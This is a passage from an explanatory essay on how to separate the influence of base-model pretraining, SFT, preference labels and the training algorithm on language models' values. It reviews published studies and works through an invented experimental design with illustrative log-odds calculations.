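Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked language models through preference training. They used short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. They told the model the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and asked it to choose what the expert would say from eight options such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

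The researchers used many such choices to estimate how a speaker weighs competing aims, by fitting a model that psychologists had developed for polite human speech. The model has separate weights for conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and *appearing* to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. A person who calls a one-star cake "not amazing" gives some weight to all three.

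Murthy and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, for eight runs in all. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight than Llama to conveying the truth, and less to appearances, with every dataset and method. As one would expect, UltraFeedback moved the models towards information and HH-RLHF moved them towards kindness, but neither dataset made the two models converge. The researchers conclude that the choice of base model and pretraining data may matter more than the feedback.

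That fits the results for reward models, and the two groups cite each other's work as concurrent. A clear exception is the estimate of the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 is pure honesty. Under PPO, all four runs ended near 0.7, so the difference between Qwen and Llama disappeared. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower.

The design also probably understates the influence of feedback. All four PPO runs used the same reward model, so changing the dataset changed the training prompts and the examples in a preliminary round of SFT, but not the scoring rule. That reward model, ArmoRM, is one of the six Llama-based models in Christian and colleagues' sample. Qwen was therefore trained with a Llama-based reward model, which might partly explain why the two models converged on that one measure. Both models had also already been post-trained,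 so the persistent difference between them could come from that earlier training.

### When a leaning counts twice

A developer who builds both the assistant and its reward model on the same base model lets the base model's leanings in twice. Suppose base model A answers the question about the greatest thing with something about love 70% of the time and something about freedom 30% of the time, and base model B does the reverse. A reward model built on A scores the answer about love 0.1 higher, and one built on B scores it 0.1 lower. The preference labels don't bear on the question. At β = 0.1, ideal training gives these shares of answers about love (all the numbers are invented):

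| Language model built on | Reward model built on A | Reward model built on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 46% |
| B | 54% | 14% |

If each language model has a reward model from its own family, the difference between the two language models grows from 40 points to 73, even though both reward models learned from identical labels. With a shared reward model, the difference would shrink to 33.

The reward terms in the earlier calculation for two priors cancel only if the reward is the same for both. Giving two teams the same preference dataset doesn't ensure that, because each team's reward model may learn a different reward from it.

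Typicality bias causes a different error. Human raters find the same kinds of answers familiar whichever model wrote them, so the bonus they give familiar answers cancels when one compares A with B. It still distorts estimates of how strongly either model favours an answer that is common in human writing. If every developer's base model leans slightly towards the cautious adviser, and raters everywhere find him familiar, then all the finished assistants will favour him more than their base models did. Readers could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that raters had considered the general's case and rejected it.

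## How to design an experiment that separates prior from feedback

An experiment can separate the possible sources of an assistant's values if it varies the base model, the SFT and the preference labels independently. Comparing the answers of rival companies' assistants, which are often similar, is easier than training models, but it can't separate these sources, however many assistants are compared.

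### Similar answers from finished models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used embeddings to score the similarity between pairs of answers, where 1 means identical. The average score between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

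Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these answers was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. In the current version of their paper, they describe this comparison as only a reference for the scale.

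Some of the effect remains. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, 61% of the pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to add variety, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. The models also agree in content. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have used that image since antiquity, so a model that imitated them faithfully might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use the results because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

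Even if models do agree more than people, there are several possible reasons. Overlapping pretraining text could make every base model favour the river. Raters with similar tastes, or the same public preference data, could push different base models towards it. And if developers trained on one another's outputs, or on web pages full of them, one early assistant's habit could have spread to the others. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but leave the question open and plan to test base models. Testing more finished models wouldn't separate these explanations, because under any of them the models would choose the river too. Twenty assistants that learned from the same earlier one would also provide closer to one independent observation than twenty.

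### The arms of the experiment

Suppose the value in question is the rejection of all war. The researchers need several base models that express it at different rates, preferably including two that differ only in part of their pretraining text, like those in the studies of varied pretraining. They then train copies of each base model in every combination of these conditions:

| Factor | Conditions |
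|---|---|
| Starting point | The base model itself, or the same model after SFT on a shared dataset |
| Preference labels | Favouring the rejection of war, the same labels reversed, or shuffled labels |
| Random seed | At least five for each combination |

Four base models would require 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 runs, which is realistic only for small models. The researchers also need to measure every base model and every SFT model before preference training.

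Bhatia and colleagues came closest to this design by reversing the labels, but they applied preference training only after SFT and had no arm with shuffled labels. They checked 100 pairs by hand to confirm that the answers took the intended stances.

The two answers in each pair should differ in little except their view of war. They must differ on that, or the labels won't carry any information about that value. If the pacifist answer is always longer, labels that favour pacifism also favour length. Reversing the labels reverses both effects, so the comparison won't reveal the problem. The researchers can avoid this by making the pacifist answer longer in exactly half of the pairs.

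The shuffled labels should also favour pacifism in exactly half of the pairs. If the researchers instead flipped a coin for each of 1,000 pairs, about 6% of the resulting sets would be split 53% to 47% or more unevenly. By the formula for RLHF, a 53/47 split at β = 0.1 shifts a model's log-odds by log(53/47)/0.1, or 1.2, which would be a large effect for an arm that is supposed to contain no preference.

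Reward models can inherit leanings from the models they are built on. In an RLHF arm, each set of labels should therefore have one reward model, shared by all the base models and built on a model family that isn't in the experiment. People could instead rate the answers throughout training, but that would cost much more. Running both DPO and RLHF would double the number of runs, but it would show whether a result depends on the algorithm.

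Training a base model directly is awkward because it has no chat format. Researchers can present each prompt as a plain transcript and use the same format in the SFT arm. Otherwise, a difference between the arms might come from the format instead of the SFT.

Several seeds are necessary because two training runs on the same data can produce different results. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds when they trained their reward models, which helps others reproduce the results but doesn't show how much they would vary across seeds. Suppose runs in the same arm typically differ by 0.3 in log-odds. Five runs for each of two base models would then give the average gap between them to within about 0.44. That is precise enough to distinguish a gap of 1.25 from zero, but not from 1. Collecting more answers from each model wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from differences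 between training runs.

### Two base models and three sets of labels

In a hypothetical example, 70% of base model A's answers reject all war, compared with 40% of base model B's. Preference training applied directly to both models shifts the log-odds of such answers by +1.5 when the labels favour them, by −1.5 when the researchers reverse the labels, and by 0 when they shuffle the labels.

| Labels | Model A | Model B | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
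|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 30 | 1.25 |
| Favouring | 91% | 75% | 16 | 1.25 |
| Reversed | 34% | 13% | 21 | 1.25 |
| Shuffled | 70% | 40% | 30 | 1.25 |

For model A, the log-odds start at log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Adding 1.5 gives 2.35, which corresponds to 91%. Model B starts at −0.41 and reaches 1.09, or 75%. The favourable labels reduce the percentage gap between the models by almost half but leave the log-odds gap unchanged, as in the earlier calculation for two priors. A shrinking gap in percentages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training washed out the prior.

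With more than two base models, the researchers can fit a line. Write $\ell$ for the log-odds of rejecting all war, and let $d$ be +1 for favourable labels, −1 for reversed labels and 0 for shuffled ones. Then

$$\ell_{\text{after}} = a + s\,\ell_{\text{before}} + f\,d.$$

Here $f$ is the effect of the labels, $s$ is the share of the original difference between base models that survives training, and $a$ is any shift that occurs regardless of the labels. In the example, $f$ = 1.5, $s$ = 1 and $a$ = 0. If training had erased three-quarters of the difference, $s$ would be 0.25, and the favourable labels would leave A at 85% and B at 80%. If the algorithm exaggerated each model's existing tendency, $s$ would be greater than 1. With $s$ = 2, shuffled labels would move A from 70% to 84% and B from 40% to 31%.

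The labels should not be too strong. At β = 0.1, the ideal formula gives a shift of 1.5 when only 54% of the labels favour pacifism. If stronger labels produced a shift of 10, model A would accept a war about once in 50,000 answers and model B about once in 15,000. The gap in log-odds would still be 1.25, but few people could collect enough answers to measure it. A larger β and a mild majority of labels keep the difference measurable. For example, a 60/40 split at β = 0.27 also gives a shift of 1.5.

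Averaging over questions can create a false change in the log-odds gap between models. Suppose model A averages 70% because it scores 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, while model B scores 40% on every question. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds of every question raises A's average to 89%, whereas it would rise to 91% if A had started at 70% on every question. The gap calculated from the averages therefore falls from 1.25 to 0.97, although it hasn't changed on any question. To avoid this error, the researchers should fit the equation question by question.

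### What each source predicts

The test should also cover a value that the labels don't bear on, such as whether a doctor may lie to spare a patient distress. Each possible source predicts a different pattern:

| Source | Favouring and reversed labels | Shuffled labels | Preference training after SFT | Value the labels don't bear on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base models keep their order and their gap in log-odds | Each model stays near its base rate | Much of the gap remains | Each model stays near its base rate |
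| SFT | The gap remains in the direct arm but closes in the SFT arm | Models stay near their rates before preference training | The models start from the level that SFT set | The models converge after SFT |
| Labels | The models move in opposite directions | No consistent movement | The models still follow the labels | No movement, unless the two values are linked |
| Algorithm | Part of the change is the same under both sets of labels | The models move consistently across seeds | Movement depends on what SFT made common | The models move even without relevant labels |

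If $s$ is close to zero in the direct arm, base models with very different starting points finish with the same log-odds, so the hypothesis that pretraining explains the difference between A and B fails. But to show that particular pretraining text is responsible, the experiment needs base models that differ only in that text.

Two base models can score the same before fine-tuning and still differ because of their pretraining. Minder and colleagues tested their models throughout pretraining on how well they followed the intended principles. The model that had read the persona's comments from the start was nearly indistinguishable from the ordinary one, and most of the difference emerged only after SFT in the persona's voice. If two base models with the same measured rate finished far apart after identical fine-tuning, that would suggest a hidden difference of this kind, but the experiment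 would need many seeds to rule out chance.

If SFT is the source, omitting it should change the result. Suppose SFT brings both A and B to 20%. Favourable labels would then raise both to 53% and reversed labels would lower both to 5%, while the models without SFT would finish at the percentages in the earlier table. The hypothesis fails if models with and without SFT finish at the same rates. A second SFT dataset with the opposite bias would give a stronger test, because the first might match the base models' existing outputs.

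If a value remains after the preference labels are reversed, the labels can't be responsible for it. Researchers should first check that the training worked by testing whether the model's implicit rewards agree with the reversed labels on new pairs. If the rewards don't agree, the value may have remained because the labels were too weak or the training was too short.

The algorithm hypothesis fails if shuffled labels produce no consistent movement across seeds and shuffles. If the models do move, the value that the labels don't bear on can help explain why. An algorithm that strengthens common answers should move that value in the same direction whether the labels favour pacifism or oppose it. But labels that favour pacifism may also select other opinions that pacifists tend to have, as the persona selection model would suggest. In that case, reversing the labels should also reverse that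 value's movement.

More than one hypothesis can be right. In the invented example, the prior explains why A rejects war more often than B in every arm, and the labels determine whether A usually rejects it. A claim about the source of A's pacifism therefore needs to specify whether it is about how A differs from another model or which side A usually takes.

### Measuring a base model's values

$\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the hardest quantity in the equation to measure, and random error in it makes the fitted line flatter. If half the measured variation between base models is noise, a true $s$ of 1 will look like 0.5, and half the prior will seem to have disappeared.

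Since the opening of a document affects who seems to be speaking, the researchers should use many kinds of opening, and the same ones for every model. Here are invented results for four:

| Opening of the document | Model A | Model B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 85% | 58% | 1.41 |
| Letter to a newspaper | 55% | 24% | 1.35 |
| Exam answer | 75% | 46% | 1.26 |
| Radio interview | 65% | 32% | 1.37 |
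| Average | 70% | 40% | 1.35 |

When models A and B receive the same opening, A rejects war more often, and the gap is stable across openings. But A rejects war less often in letters than B does in blog posts, so testing A on letters and B on blog posts would rank them in the wrong order. A comparison that uses the same opening for both models can therefore be more reliable than either model's score.

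*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows how to elicit characters from a base model systematically. It uses checkpoints of Olmo 3 and combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction to adopt a character, which gives 100 answers per character. An AI judge scores each answer for the intended trait and for coherence. The coherence score helps distinguish rambling answers from neutral ones.

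Comparing a base model with its finished version requires a format that both can complete. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures the effect of a character in log-odds after pretraining, SFT, DPO and the final stage. One of its formats describes someone in the third person, gives four example questions answered A, B, A and B, and leaves that person's next choice blank. The alternating answers keep the examples from favouring one letter. Minder and colleagues used plain text for base models and a chat format for finished ones, and warn that the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

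A third-person question may measure what the model predicts about people rather than its own default answer. For *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues collected 21,008 answers from four recent models to questions based on the World Values Survey. The prompts asked a model to adapt to a user from a country, to play someone from there, or to predict how people there would answer. The three types of prompt gave different results, and asking for a prediction moved answers towards real survey responses most reliably for three of the four models.

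Researchers need to measure and report the three meanings of "holding" a value separately, because preference training could change one and not the others. To measure the default, they leave the character unspecified in an assistant transcript. To measure the share, they sample openings from a stated mix of ordinary texts. To test for a constant, they assign characters whom the value doesn't suit, such as a warlord.

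### Rewording and option order

Small changes in the wording of a question can change even a finished model's answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested models on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. They wrote ten versions of the opening question, with differences as small as "view" instead of "opinion". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions and a Mistral model to 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

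*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the full text of an option instead of its number, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

Both studies set the sampling temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. At that setting, a model whose probability of agreeing falls from 51% to 49% seems to reverse its opinion. The results show that a single wording is unreliable, but they may exaggerate how much the underlying probabilities changed. The experiment should record the probability of each answer, or estimate it from many samples at temperature 1.

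Averaging a model's log-odds over both orders can remove a simple position bias. Suppose being listed first raises an option's log-odds by 1. Model A, which rejects war 70% of the time without this bias, would reject it 86% of the time if that option came first and 46% if it came second. This difference is larger than the one between A and B, but the average of the two log-odds is A's original 0.85. Dierking and colleagues used both orders in training and testing so that their models couldn't learn to pick a position instead of an answer.

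The experiment should also test models in formats that didn't appear in training, because otherwise it may measure a habit of answering one question format. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) retested trained models with four variants of the original question format. Two variants gave broadly similar results. For one that required a letter, the paper suggests that the models may have been less consistent because they had trained on numbered options.

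Some evidence suggests that values are more stable than this. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the prompt mainly affected how strongly models expressed a value, and seldom whether they encouraged or discouraged it. But the models had to say which of ten broad values applied to a scenario. This partly tests comprehension, and models may well be steadier at it than at taking sides on war.

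### Forced choices, free answers and AI judges

A forced choice can also produce an opinion that a model wouldn't otherwise express. When Röttger and colleagues gave models the four options without insisting on one, even the model that chose most often failed to pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. Three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of these failures, 95% included a statement that the model couldn't hold opinions, and 63% gave arguments for both sides.

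Khan and colleagues revisited a study that asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Its broad findings didn't replicate when models could answer that they were indifferent. The experiment on war should therefore allow neutral answers, report their share separately, and calculate the log-odds only from answers that take a side. Otherwise, SFT that teaches a model to avoid the subject might look like it changed the model's opinion.

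A study can't switch from multiple choice to free answers partway through, even though free answers are closer to how people use assistants. Röttger and colleagues also asked two models to write short opinion pieces and similar texts with a clear stance. With free text instead of multiple choice, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction, so a researcher who tested the base model with multiple choice and the finished model with free text could mistake the effect of the format for an effect of training. Changes in wording also led GPT-3.5 to give contradictory free answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

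Free answers also need to be classified, usually by an AI judge. Röttger and colleagues checked their judge against 200 hand-labelled answers and found at least 99% accuracy for both models. That is reassuring, although a judge that labelled every answer as disagreeing with the proposition would have scored 79%. Bhatia and colleagues found 92% agreement on a sample of 100 answers.

An AI judge that is accurate on clear cases may be less accurate on contested ones. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers, and found that AI judges' scores correlated less well with the average human rating when the raters disagreed or the answers were similar in quality. Some of this drop is statistical, since correlations fall when the answers differ less in quality, even if the judge is just as accurate. But a study of values will consist mostly of contested questions, so its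 judge needs testing on them.

Even unbiased errors by the judge can make a prior seem to fade. Suppose the judge misclassifies 8% of answers in each direction. Before training, models A and B, at 70% and 40%, appear to be at 67% and 42%. After favourable labels, their 91% and 75% appear as 85% and 71%. The measured gap in log-odds falls from 1.04 to 0.82, although the true gap is 1.25 both times. If $q$ is the measured share and $e$ is the judge's error rate in each direction, the true share is

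$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

The correction works only if $e$ is accurate, and the error rate may differ between stages. A judge that labels an assistant's tidy paragraphs correctly may mislabel a blog post that breaks off halfway. People therefore need to label a sample of answers from every stage, including the base model, without knowing which stage or arm each answer came from.
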